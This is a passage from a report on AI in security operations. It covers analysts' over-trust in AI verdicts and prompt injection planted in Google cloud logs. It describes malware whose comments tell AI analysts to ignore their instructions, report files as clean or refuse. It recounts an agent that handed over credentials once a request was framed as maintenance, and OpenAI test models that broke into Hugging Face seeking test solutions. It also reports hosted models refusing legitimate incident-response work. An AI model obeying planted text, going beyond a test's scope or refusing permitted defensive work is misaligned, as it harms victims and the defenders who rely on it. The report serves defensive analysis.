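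Some of the extra trust was reasonable. Bono had told the analysts that 95% of the agent's "not malicious" verdicts were correct. In each set, the agent had cleared 20 emails, of which 19 were harmless and one was malicious. On these emails, analysts with AI raised about four fewer false alarms on average than analysts without it but missed 0.29 more attacks, or one more attack for about every 14 false alarms avoided. A company that would rather check 14 harmless emails than miss one attack would have been better off without the agent's verdicts on these emails.

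The product itself also closes the emails it judges harmless before any analyst sees them. Suppose a company receives 1,000 reported emails, 100 of them malicious, and the agent flags 80 of the malicious ones and 20 harmless ones. At the rates in the trial, the results would be roughly as follows.

| Way of working | Emails that analysts read | Malicious emails caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
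| No AI | 1,000 | 82 | 318 |
| Analysts read everything and see the AI's verdicts | 1,000 | 81 | 134 |
| AI closes what it judges harmless | 100 | 70 | 11 |

Bono recommends the last arrangement, arguing that analysts mostly agree with the agent's all-clears. But analysts still caught 54% of the planted misses, and in this example they would find 11 more attacks by reading the 900 additional emails that the agent cleared. In Bono's analysis of an agent with this accuracy, the share of attacks caught fell from 79% without AI to 70% with it. The difference shrank to four points after an adjustment for experience and could be due to chance. The trial's headline result, 6.5 times as many malicious emails found per minute, assumes an agent that makes no mistakes.

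The 46% figure is limited because each analyst saw only one planted miss, was using the agent for the first time and earned more for working quickly. The order of the emails may also have contributed. For analysts with AI, the planted miss always came in the later part of the set, among emails that were almost all harmless, but for the control group it could come anywhere. Another group received the emails in the same order as the analysts with AI, but without the verdicts. Its results could show how much the order mattered, but the paper doesn't report how that group did on the planted errors.

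In *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, Malamas and Koutras (2026) studied how trust changed over a longer sequence of alerts. Their participants, not all of them professional analysts, triaged simulated alerts with an AI that sometimes gave misleading advice. Some people gradually checked its recommendations less before accepting them. Others saw errors early and kept overriding it even after it improved. Confident wording made people more likely to accept a recommendation, regardless of its quality. Malamas and Koutras do not report the number of participants or any effect sizes. According to the paper, everyone saw the same alerts in the same order, so it is unclear how some people saw errors earlier than others.

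Experiments outside security have found similar effects. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes one with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra effort. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes another with over 1,300 teachers, who were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grade when they believed an AI had given it.

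However, the effect varies between groups. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public on an identification task. After adjustment for age, practice results and other differences, the West Point group had about 60% lower odds of following incorrect AI advice on easy cases. A review of AI explanations, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Evidence of the bias was much weaker in studies where experts did their real tasks, perhaps because paid online participants had little reason to check the advice. Results from teachers or online workers may therefore exaggerate the problem in a SOC, though Bono's participants were professionals doing a familiar task and still missed many more attacks.

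### Less fatigue or less checking

People who favour AI in the SOC argue that it relieves alert fatigue, the loss of attention that comes from sorting through many false alarms, and leaves analysts fresh for difficult cases. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) cites a survey in which two-thirds of SOC teams could not keep pace with their alerts. In Bono's phishing trial, analysts with AI spent 53% more time on each malicious email, as one would expect if this argument were right.

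In Microsoft's trial with novices, Copilot users reported less effort but did not find the work significantly less draining. Sivesind (2026), in *Why AI Is Actually Increasing the Cognitive Load on Cyber Teams*, reports on a survey of 856 security professionals by ISC2, an industry association. AI had lowered stress for 48% of them and raised it for 32%, and 63% were spending more time checking its output. Some of the fatigue may move from sorting alerts to checking the AI's answers.

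The opposing argument is that analysts come to approve recommendations without really checking them. An analyst who sees 50 correct recommendations in a row has little reason to examine the next one closely. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch an agent's errors by reviewing its outputs, and need to supervise it while it works. Making recommendations easier to check might help. Research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* found that explanations can increase undue trust, but reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's advice also helps, although in a SOC this would lose much of the time the AI saves.

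Analysts may also lose skills that they no longer practise. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues this by comparing them to people who can no longer read maps, but does not measure skill loss among analysts. Beginners may be most at risk, because they learn to recognise attacks by doing the first sorting themselves. The study at the university SOC does not show whether this happens, because the researchers gave the assistant only to experienced analysts, and other staff used it for just four months.

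Both arguments could be right about different analysts or different stages of adoption. They predict different results for measurements that a SOC could make.

| Measurement | If AI relieves fatigue and improves judgement | If approval becomes a formality |
|---|---|---|
| Share of planted errors that analysts override | Stays level or rises over months | Falls over months |
| The same share late in a busy shift | Drops less than accuracy does without AI | Drops sharply as the queue grows |
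| Logs opened before accepting an all-clear | Analysts keep checking the important ones | Analysts open fewer and fewer |
| Accuracy in regular sessions without AI | Stays level | Falls below its level before adoption |

To measure how well analysts catch the AI's mistakes, a SOC has to plant errors, because real ones may be rare and may go unnoticed. It also has to count how often analysts override correct advice, since someone who rejected everything would catch every planted error. *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI system that rates teaching videos, measured both. Experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the largest errors but 29% of the smallest, so a SOC that plants only obvious mistakes would overestimate how well its analysts catch errors.

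The test also needs a comparison without AI. *Governing AI-Assisted Security Operations* (2026) proposes giving the same analysts matched tasks with and without AI, and recording their time, their confidence and the quality of their evidence. Small tests can mislead. If analysts catch 10 of 20 planted errors, their true detection rate could plausibly be from about 27% to 73%, so a SOC would need to plant errors over many months to tell whether its analysts were becoming less careful.

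## Flaws and attacks found in the field

Researchers chose the conditions for the experiments and trials described so far. Evidence from outside the laboratory comes from three kinds of work, which support different conclusions. Demonstrating a flaw in a product that companies already use shows that an attack can work on a real system, but not that anyone has carried one out. Malware containing text written for AI models shows that attackers are trying to mislead those models, but not that they succeed. Scans count the AI systems that strangers can reach, and decoy servers record what strangers do with them, but these methods rarely show that anyone has broken into a particular company.

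### Instructions in Google's cloud logs

Gemini Cloud Assist, an assistant in Google's cloud service, explains log entries and answers questions about a customer's systems. In March 2025, the security company Tenable published an advisory, *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability*, reporting that an outsider could plant instructions in the logs the assistant read. Tenable's *The Trifecta* gives a longer account.

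The researchers set up a mock victim with a small public program on Google's cloud and sent the program a web request. They put their text in the field that identifies the visitor's software, and it went into the log with the rest of the request. The text began by imitating the end of the log entry, so that Gemini would not treat what followed as log data. Pandey and Bhujang later found that forged structure of this kind was the most effective way to corrupt an undefended SOC assistant's summaries.

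The attacker needed no account or password, but the victim had to ask Gemini to explain that entry, or ask an ordinary question that made it search the logs, such as which program had run most recently. Gemini then included the researchers' message in its answer, with a link to a phishing page, which imitates a real website to collect passwords. The victim still had to click the link and enter a password. The trick was easy to miss because Google's interface showed the full log text only after an extra click.

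Tenable also argued that an attacker could misuse Gemini's access to other Google APIs. The attacker might use planted text to make Gemini look up badly configured permissions and put the results in a link that would send those results to the attacker. Tenable wrote that this "should be possible" but did not demonstrate it. It did prove that an outsider could put a dangerous link into the assistant's answer, and it rated the risk as medium.

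Google reported a fix on 5 March 2025, eleven weeks after Tenable told it about the flaw. Log summaries now show addresses as plain text instead of clickable links. This makes phishing harder, because users can see where a link leads and have to copy it themselves. But this change alone would not stop planted text from convincing an analyst that a break-in was a routine test, because a false explanation needs no link. Google may have made other changes that Tenable does not describe.

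Tenable gives no success rate for the attack and describes no attack on a real customer. An attempt would have taken very little effort, though, because an attacker could have sent the same text to every public service on Google's cloud and waited for someone to ask about the logs.

For *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers*, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz have since tested live AI agents that organisations had left open to the internet. One agent refused a direct request for its cloud credentials, but returned them when the researchers described the same action as routine maintenance. The attack worked because the agent required no login and nothing restricted what it could fetch. The researchers could also see the refusal and rephrase their request, which an attacker who can only write to a log usually can't do.

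### Malware that addresses AI analysts

Security companies use language models to read suspicious programs, and some malware now contains text meant for those models. The first public example was Skynet, which an anonymous user in the Netherlands uploaded to VirusTotal in early June 2025. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a passage in Skynet that told any model reading it to forget its instructions and report that it had found no malware. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 both ignored the passage and continued their analysis. Check Point's *AI Evasion* reports that the company's AI analysis system also flagged the file as malicious.

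Skynet was unfinished. It set up resources that it never used, and it printed the files it collected to the screen instead of sending them to anyone. Check Point Research thought it might be an experiment and could only guess why its author had included the text. The few tests suggest that the wording was weak, but they don't show that the same models would resist a better attempt.

A year later, similar text appeared in much more capable malware. In June 2026, attackers spread Hades, a program that steals passwords and access keys, through public collections of code that developers build into their own software. Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers* counts 471 affected package versions in the wider campaign. Hades's main file began with a long comment. Computers skip comments when they run a program, but a language model reading the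 file from the top would read this one first. According to Socket, the comment contained fake system instructions and forbidden material, intended to make the model refuse to continue before it reached the malicious code.

StepSecurity (2026) describes the aim differently, saying that the text told the model to ignore the code and report the package as clean. Both companies list the same release of the machine-learning package ensmallen as infected, so the comment may have been written to do both. A false clean verdict is harder to catch because it looks like a finished analysis, whereas a refusal is obvious if anyone checks for it.

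Hades also planted instructions or commands in the settings of 14 AI coding assistants and similar tools, so that opening a project with an assistant could start the malware again. It checked every minute whether an access token it had stolen still worked, and tried to delete the user's files if it didn't. Revoking a stolen token quickly is normally good practice, but an AI defender that did so automatically could have caused the malware to delete a developer's files. It would have been safer to stop the malware on the machine first.

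SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes Mac malware that the researchers link with high confidence to activity aligned with North Korea. The malware can steal browser data and stored passwords, and it gives its operator remote control of the computer. It also contains 38 fake system messages about expired access, full disks, a lack of memory and repeated failures. These imitate the format an analysis tool might use to pass a file to a model, so the model might mistake them for reports about its own session and stop the analysis early. Most of the messages present false evidence without giving instructions.

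Later in 2026, the security company ESET found a script that the Russia-aligned group UAC-0099 had used against a target in Ukraine. The script downloaded further malware and included a comment asking for help with building a nuclear weapon, so that an AI model would refuse to analyse the file. Because the group had checked for well-known analysis programs in other recent attacks, ESET thinks the attackers expected an AI system among the target's defences. ESET also mentions a package that repeated one phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently so that a model would reach its limit on text before it got to the malicious part.

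### Whether the text works

The reports on Hades, Gaslight and the Ukrainian case describe no tests of the text on a model. SentinelLABS says VirusTotal's engines had not detected Gaslight by 23 June, but those engines examine files by conventional means, and Gaslight's fake messages were aimed at language models. Socket's AI scanner flagged one package from the Hades campaign, but this did not test the comment because the package lacked the file containing it.

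Laboratory results suggest that such bait is weak against a strong model. In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026), misleading comments, legal threats and weapons-related text had no effect on Claude Opus 4.6 in any of seven tests. The model did refuse in all three runs on a file with readable functions that worked like real malware. Genuine malicious code may therefore cause refusals more readily than a comment about weapons, and defenders have to plan for refusals even if no attacker tries to provoke them. The tests were few, though, and a company that checks thousands of files a day may use a cheaper model for the first look.

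Public reports could understate how often the text works, because researchers write about files that somebody has identified as malicious and may never learn of a file that an AI analyst wrongly cleared. But the text can also reveal the malware. Ordinary software has little reason to contain fake system messages or questions about nuclear weapons, and a simple search can find them without a language model. Socket stresses that detecting malware by its signature or behaviour still works, because the comment doesn't change what the program does.

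To prove that the attack works, researchers would have to run the same malware through the same analysis tool many times, with and without the text, and compare the verdicts. They would also have to record what the tool did when the model gave no answer, because a refusal would be as useful to the attacker as a clean verdict if the tool then let the file through. If the tool sent the file to an analyst instead, the text would take up the analyst's time but would not hide the malware.

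Attackers could also exploit that second arrangement by sending many baited files at once. ESET warns that they might steer AI agents towards actions that need human review and take advantage of the delay. It still recommends further checks whenever a model gives no answer, and advises companies not to let any single model decide that code is safe.

### Counting open servers

Attackers can reach some AI systems directly because the owners have left them open to the internet. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines has to protect the model's API. Ollama, a popular program for running such models, by default accepts connections only from the machine it runs on. Its local API requires no login (Cornelißen, 2026, *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*). If the owner opens that API to the internet, anyone can use, copy or add models. Servers that offer tools to models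 through MCP carry a similar risk, because the protocol doesn't require a login.

SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* describes a joint project with the scanning company Censys that scanned for open Ollama servers and counted them. The security company Rapid7 did a similar scan. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* (2026) and GuidePoint Security's *When MCP Deployment Security Makes You Say AI, AI, AI* report counts of MCP servers.

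| Scan | Method and date | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Ollama (SentinelLABS and Censys) | Repeated scans over 293 days, published in January 2026 | 175,108 servers, of which about 23,000 formed a persistent core |
| Ollama (Rapid7, reported by Cornelißen) | One scan on 10 November 2026 | 7,675 servers |
| MCP (Censys) | Scans from 24 to 28 April 2026 | 12,520 services |
| MCP (GuidePoint Security) | Search for one common type of installation, June 2026 | 2,045 servers after removal of duplicates |

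The two Ollama counts cover different periods, so the difference between them does not show a decline. SentinelLABS counted every server seen over 293 days, 36% of which appeared only once, whereas Rapid7 counted those it found open on one day. The longer count may also include some machines more than once, because home internet connections often change addresses. Censys's figures suggest growth, with 63% more exposed AI infrastructure after nine months, according to *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (Pogorelec, 2026).

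The MCP counts depend just as much on the method. Censys had counted 12,520 after only four days of scanning and more than 21,000 by 6 May. It attributes such rapid changes to both wider scanning and new servers.

A scan also shows only what a server offers. In the joint study, 48% of Ollama servers reported that they supported tool calls. A model on such a server can ask for a tool, but the owner may not have connected one. Censys sorted MCP services by the names of their tools and found 687 for controlling a computer, 411 for logs and monitoring, and nine for defensive security. It didn't run any of the tools, so it couldn't tell how many worked. One server advertised the settings of a production database and what looked like many API keys. Censys concluded that the server was probably a decoy, because none of the data looked genuine.

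This matters more to SOCs than the count of nine defensive servers suggests, because SOCs also use general tools for searching logs and running commands. GuidePoint's incident responders became interested in the problem while connecting AI to the tools they use daily, including the SIEM Splunk and the EDR products of SentinelOne and CrowdStrike. They found one open server that had tools for login records and firewall rules, as well as a tool that could run any command. An intruder who could use them all might be able to read the evidence of the break-in and tamper with it. GuidePoint chose not to try the tools. Claude categorised the servers and wrote many of the descriptions, and the team only spot-checked the categories.

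### From an open server to a breach

Wiz went further and called some of the tools. About 70% of the exposed MCP servers in its study listed their tools to a stranger, 42% returned real data, and 10% gave access to a sensitive system. At those rates, the counts for 1,000 exposed servers would be as follows.

| What a stranger can do, or has done | Servers out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| See the full list of tools | About 700 |
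| Get real data by calling a tool | About 420 |
| Reach a sensitive system | About 100 |
| Has actually stolen or damaged something | Unknown |

Many of these servers are harmless. Wiz points out that some allow anonymous access by design, and a server that only gives weather forecasts has little worth stealing. A Rapid7 study of published MCP software found that running arbitrary code was the least common capability. Rapid7 saw more danger in combinations of ordinary tools, such as one that fetches web content and another that writes files. The study examined code repositories rather than scanning the internet, so it doesn't show what companies have left open.

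One server in Wiz's study let anyone retrieve an organisation's complete record of flaws in its software, including the file and line of each flaw and the warnings that staff had dismissed as false alarms. An attacker could have used this record to learn where to break in and which warnings the defenders were likely to ignore. Other servers offered tools for changing or deleting records. Wiz did not call these tools, so it could not confirm that they all worked.

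Misuse of such a server would be hard to spot. The server connects to the database or issue tracker with its own stored credentials, so a stranger's request looks like any other and causes no failed login. If a company finds an open server, the absence of alerts therefore gives it little reason to assume nobody has used it.

Scans can also give conflicting results about basic facts. Wiz found that nearly all the exposed servers in its scan used the original 2024 version of MCP, which had no login mechanism. Censys found that 89% in its scan used a version from March 2025, which supports logins but leaves it to the owner to require them. Under MCP, the scanner proposes a version and the server normally accepts it if it can, so each result may partly depend on which version the scanner proposed.

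### What strangers do with open servers

According to Cornelißen, Rapid7's November scan found 7,675 open Ollama servers, and the model lists on 4,209 of them (54.8%) showed signs that strangers had already used the server. The lists on 3,091 servers contained suspicious markers, some with the server's own address in the name. On 1,817 servers, someone had loaded a model from a bare IP address.

This is stronger evidence than an open connection, because it suggests that outsiders changed something on the server. It doesn't show that they stole data or got into the rest of the network. The share of servers that outsiders have used could be higher, since querying an existing model adds nothing to the list. Whether any of these servers supported a SOC is unknown. If one did, an outsider who replaced its model could control the verdicts without prompt injection.

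Decoy servers record visitors' behaviour in more detail. In late October 2026, the company Vectoral set up 14 decoys that looked like badly configured model servers. Lenhard (2026), in *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network*, reports 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses over four weeks. The first malicious request arrived within five hours. Roughly three quarters of all requests only checked what was on the server, such as which models or software versions. Only about 6% of the addresses, or roughly 680, sent any request for a model to generate output. Some of the requests that checked the server's contents may have come from researchers, who send similar ones when they scan for open servers. The total number of requests is therefore a poor measure of the number of attacks.

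Other decoys attracted more serious attacks. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that attackers stole credentials, ran commands, mined cryptocurrency and attempted prompt injection on Wiz's decoys. Sekoia, another security company, ran a decoy with Flowise, a tool for building AI applications. One attacker stole the decoy's credentials and tried to misuse its AI agent.

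Attackers have also begun to automate the hijacking of exposed AI models. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes an AI agent that takes over such models and uses them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency. Researchers' decoys show that attackers look for open AI systems and know how to exploit them. Because researchers deliberately leave decoys open and easy to find, attacks on them can't be used to estimate how many real companies have suffered such attacks.

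### Stolen keys and copied models

Attackers who steal a company's API key can use its hosted model without finding an open server. Lenhard describes a market that resells access to American models at a steep discount, using stolen keys and accounts registered in bulk. A stranger who used up an AI defender's quota could leave the company without its model during an attack.

Keys can leak through the software that connects a company to its model providers. LiteLLM, for example, passes requests to many different providers and usually holds the keys for them. In a 2026 attack, a malicious version of LiteLLM was available for 2 hours and 32 minutes before PyPI, the main public index of Python packages, quarantined it (PyPI, 2026). LiteLLM has about 1,700 installs a minute, and PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of them fetched the newest version automatically, which implies roughly 100,000 to 130,000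 installs of the malicious version. The number of affected organisations was probably much smaller, because automated systems often install the same package repeatedly and an install may not have given the attackers a working key.

A company can protect itself by specifying the exact version it installs and waiting a few days before accepting a new one. But waiting also delays security fixes, which is dangerous when attackers can turn a published flaw into an exploit within a day. It would make sense to review urgent security updates separately and install them without the wait.

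The same market could help someone copy a hosted model, because thousands of accounts could collect many written answers without standing out. But bulk account sales don't prove that the buyers are copying models, since many may only want cheap access. Even a provider that compared queries across accounts would have to infer the buyers' purpose from the pattern.

For most defenders, large-scale copying of a general-purpose hosted model is a smaller concern than a stolen key, since attackers can usually rent the model anyway. Copying matters more for a specialised detector that its owner doesn't sell to the public, because a good copy would let attackers test their malware in private.

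## Incidents in which defenders lost access to a hosted model

Defenders can lose access to a hosted model even if nobody steals their key or uses up their quota. In July 2026, guardrails stopped the company Hugging Face from using hosted models for much of its investigation of a break-in. A month earlier, a government order had cut off every customer of one of those models within hours.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

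Hugging Face runs a website where people publish and download AI models and datasets. Between 9 and 13 July 2026, an AI agent broke into its internal systems through the software that processes uploaded datasets, collected credentials and moved through several clusters (groups of linked servers). According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model helped to find the intrusion by separating real signals from everyday noise in the company's security data. Several of those signals together revealed the intrusion.

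The attacker's recorded actions span about four and a half days and stopped only after the security team cut off the attacker's network access. Hugging Face published a longer technical report on 27 July, which the IT company noze summarises in *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Several tools, including the SIEM, had produced signals, but the alerts were given too low a priority and nobody saw the whole picture while the attack was running. This is hard to reconcile with the first disclosure, unless the signals were connected only near the end.

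The timing made things worse, because about two thirds of the attacker's actions fell on the Saturday and Sunday, according to noze's daily counts. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a high-severity signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that the attacker was a combination of its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability with reduced refusals, and the models had gone looking for the test's solutions. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's finding that the only customer content the models reached was five datasets that seemed to relate to the test.

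The responders had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events to learn what had happened in which order, which credentials the attacker had touched, and which activity was a decoy. Hugging Face estimates that AI agents did in hours what would usually take days. The agents also had to decode the evidence, because the attacker had split up and encrypted much of what it sent. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that the team recovered after working out the encryption. A team that stopped at the simple search might have left many stolen credentials in use.

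The team first tried hosted models, whose guardrails blocked requests that contained real attack commands and malicious code. The first disclosure did not name the models, but *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. With its help they decoded most of the attacker's encrypted material, and none of the stolen credentials in the evidence left the company again.

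This account comes from one company, whose business depends on open models, and its disclosure doesn't include the number of requests the guardrails blocked. Anthropic's statements make the account plausible, though. On 1 July, Anthropic had restored Claude Fable 5 after a suspension, with a stricter guardrail. It warned in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the change would block more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Blocked requests to Fable went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, but Hugging Face reported refusals from Opus as well.

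### Why guardrails block incident responders

Anthropic's guardrail includes classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. The classifiers have difficulty because a responder and an attacker can send exactly the same request. Both might paste in a scrambled command and ask what it does, the responder to find out what someone stole and the attacker to check a tool before using it. The two cases differ in who owns the target system and who gave permission, but the command contains neither fact. An attacker can also type the same explanation of who they are that a responder would give. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which could lead to a repair or to a break-in.

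The provider therefore has to choose between blocking more harmless requests and allowing more harmful ones. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that it knows are probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin, and made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A larger margin catches more harmful requests. It also weakens jailbreaks, since a prompt that gets slightly past the classifier usually unlocks only something harmless.

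The harm to defenders can be large because they probably send far more requests containing attack code than attackers do. For example, a provider might receive 100,000 such requests a day, 99,000 from defenders and 1,000 from attackers.

| Setting of the classifier | Attackers' requests that get through | Defenders' requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient (blocks 80% of attackers' requests and 3% of defenders') | 200 | 2,970 |
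| Strict (blocks 99% of attackers' requests and 30% of defenders') | 10 | 29,700 |

The strict setting blocks 190 more requests from attackers and 26,730 more from defenders, or about 140 defender requests for each additional attacker request. That may be justified for a model that could do great damage if misused, but not if attackers can get the same help elsewhere.

Even a low refusal rate can ruin an investigation. If a team splits 17,000 events into batches of 50 and the guardrail blocks a tenth of the batches, 1,700 events go unread. The batches most likely to be blocked are those containing the attacker's code, which the team most needs to understand. Some malware already contains text meant to provoke such refusals.

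A coordinating program also has to recognise when it has been blocked. OpenAI's troubleshooting guide distinguishes system-level blocks, in which the service may return an error, slow the request down or send it to a different model, from refusals, in which the model returns an ordinary response that declines to help. A program that expects a written analysis could file a refusal as one. Rerouting is harder to spot, since the answer may look complete but come from a weaker model. A SOC should record each answer and the model that produced it.

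### The argument over guardrails

After the incident, Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission." During an attack, a hosted tool might refuse to examine malicious code, or its provider might flag the defender's account. Delangue also argued that attackers' agents respect no guardrails, so defenders need the same capabilities, and that open models are the fastest way to get them to everyone. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, said that limiting American models on tasks that Chinese models do without trouble only makes America less competitive.

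Providers justify restricting access by pointing to what their strongest models can do. Anthropic says that Claude Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same underlying model with stronger guardrails, and without those guardrails every Fable customer would have those abilities. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, says that OpenAI released its cyber capabilities only to trusted defenders to give them an advantage over attackers. He also notes that other companies have since released open-weight models with cyber capabilities, which reduces that advantage.

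The intrusion partly supports both sides. Guardrails slowed the defenders, but the attack came from models that OpenAI was running with reduced refusals and without the classifiers it uses for customers. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* stresses that the test measured the models' maximum ability, not their behavior for ordinary customers. The usual safeguards would plausibly have made the attack less likely, but nobody has shown that they would have prevented it.

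Hugging Face's disclosure was more moderate than its chief executive's comments. In it, the company described the experience as "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and said it was passing its feedback to the providers. It advised other defenders to choose and check, before an incident, a capable model they can run themselves.

The value of a refusal depends on how much it hinders an attacker. Refusing to decode the attacker's material on a hosted model did little to hinder attackers, because they can download GLM-5.2, which could also decode it. Refusing to write a new exploit with the strongest model available may hinder them a great deal. In its draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks, Anthropic similarly considers first how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools. However, both kinds of request may contain the same exploit code, so a classifier strict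 enough to stop requests for new exploits will often block requests to decode existing ones.

### Verified access for defenders

Anthropic and OpenAI both try to solve this by checking who the customer is, separately from what the customer types, and approved customers get fewer refusals. The terms changed repeatedly during 2026. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program had a single level of access until October, when it introduced three tiers. OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot in February and now runs it as part of Daybreak, its range of security products. In August, OpenAI added two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026).

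Most SOCs would need only the lower tier of either programme. The table gives the terms as of late November and early December 2026, from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and OpenAI's Daybreak help page.

| | Anthropic: Defense Access | OpenAI: Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Security operations, incident response, malware analysis, checking of vulnerabilities | Incident response, malware analysis, code review, checking of vulnerabilities and patches |
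| Who can apply | Organisations, and individuals on paid plans | Organisations, governments and adult individuals, but not in every region |
| Approval time | Target of two days | No stated target |
| Models with fewer refusals | Recent Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, including Mythos 5.2 | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some earlier models |
| What stays blocked | Extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and other prohibited uses; some permitted work by mistake | Unauthorised or malicious use; some requests that look too risky or ambiguous |
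| Data retention | Required, with some exemptions | A separate setting; approval does not bring zero data retention |

The higher tiers are for people who have permission to attack systems to test them. Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team Access within two weeks but is currently taking longer. It reviews applications for its top tier with the US government. OpenAI accepts only organisations for Daybreak Red. Daybreak Red still matters to some SOCs because OpenAI's newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, keep their standard safeguards under Blue. A responder with Blue access has to use an older model or accept the usual refusals.

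It is sensible to apply for access before an incident, because a two-day wait is short for an approval but long during an attack. If Hugging Face had applied under these terms when the attack began, it would have spent nearly half of the four and a half days waiting, even if Anthropic had met its two-day target. An earlier October version of Anthropic's page promised an answer within seven business days. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme only after the intrusion.

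Approval alone may not reduce refusals. On most of Anthropic's products for organisations, an administrator has to assign the access to particular workspaces or roles. OpenAI leaves reduced refusals off by default, and its API customers have to enable them for a project and then select them in the request. An approved SOC could still get standard refusals during an attack if its coordinating program leaves out one setting.

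Security requirements can also interrupt service. Anthropic currently requires Defense Access customers to replace their API keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it will no longer allow long-lived keys. These rules make a stolen key much less useful, but an AI defender that relies on a long-lived key will lose access on that date unless someone first switches it to short-lived credentials.

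Companies that pay another firm to run their SOC face a further hurdle, because both programmes cover only a customer's own systems by default. Anthropic requires a security firm to get separate approval, which takes about a week, before using its access for clients. If the firm provides a managed service, its own staff must operate the model. OpenAI forbids customers to extend Daybreak to outsiders and refers them to a partner programme. Anthropic's earlier October page listed reasons for turning an organisation down, such as doubts about its identity, the laws it operates under, or a customer base made up mainly of military, intelligence or police bodies. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes the result as a new centre of power, in which AI companies help decide which defenders get the strongest tools.

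Defenders who have this access can lose it. Anthropic may limit or withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its policies. OpenAI removed some individuals' access to Daybreak Blue after a technical fault in its verification process. It apologised and invited them to reapply, but did not promise to approve them.

### What happens to the evidence

Under zero data retention, a provider does not keep a customer's requests and answers after processing them. This matters in an investigation because logs may contain passwords, access keys and personal data. But providers have a reason to keep records, because some misuse can be detected only across many requests.

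Anthropic requires everyone in its verification programme to accept data retention, unless their organisation already has an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models. When it released Fable 5, it similarly chose to keep customers' data for 30 days to study and stop jailbreaks. Anthropic conceded in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that this policy "carries real costs". Microsoft reportedly restricted its employees' use of Fable 5 because of the policy, according to Windows Report's *Anthropic Suspends Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Following US Government Order*.

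Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* may offer a compromise by keeping the records in cloud storage that the customer controls. Anthropic is introducing it in phases, so not everyone can use it yet. OpenAI handles retention separately from Daybreak, so a company that wants fewer refusals and zero data retention has to arrange both.

A SOC could try to remove secrets from the logs before sending them. In the Hugging Face case, ordinary search patterns would have missed most of them, because the team found three quarters of the recovered secrets only after working out the attacker's encryption. The team would have needed a capable model to remove the secrets before it could send the logs to a hosted model.

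### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, Fable for general use and Mythos for a small group of trusted organisations. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, it received a US government export-control directive to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and its own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models continued to work.

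In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the developer Simon Willison (2026) recorded when the model became unavailable. A script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute got its last reply shortly before 9:58 p.m. Eastern time. The next attempt returned an error that recommended Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic had received the government's order a little over four and a half hours earlier. A person who sees that error can switch models in seconds, but an automated defender will keep calling the unavailable model unless someone has programmed an alternative.

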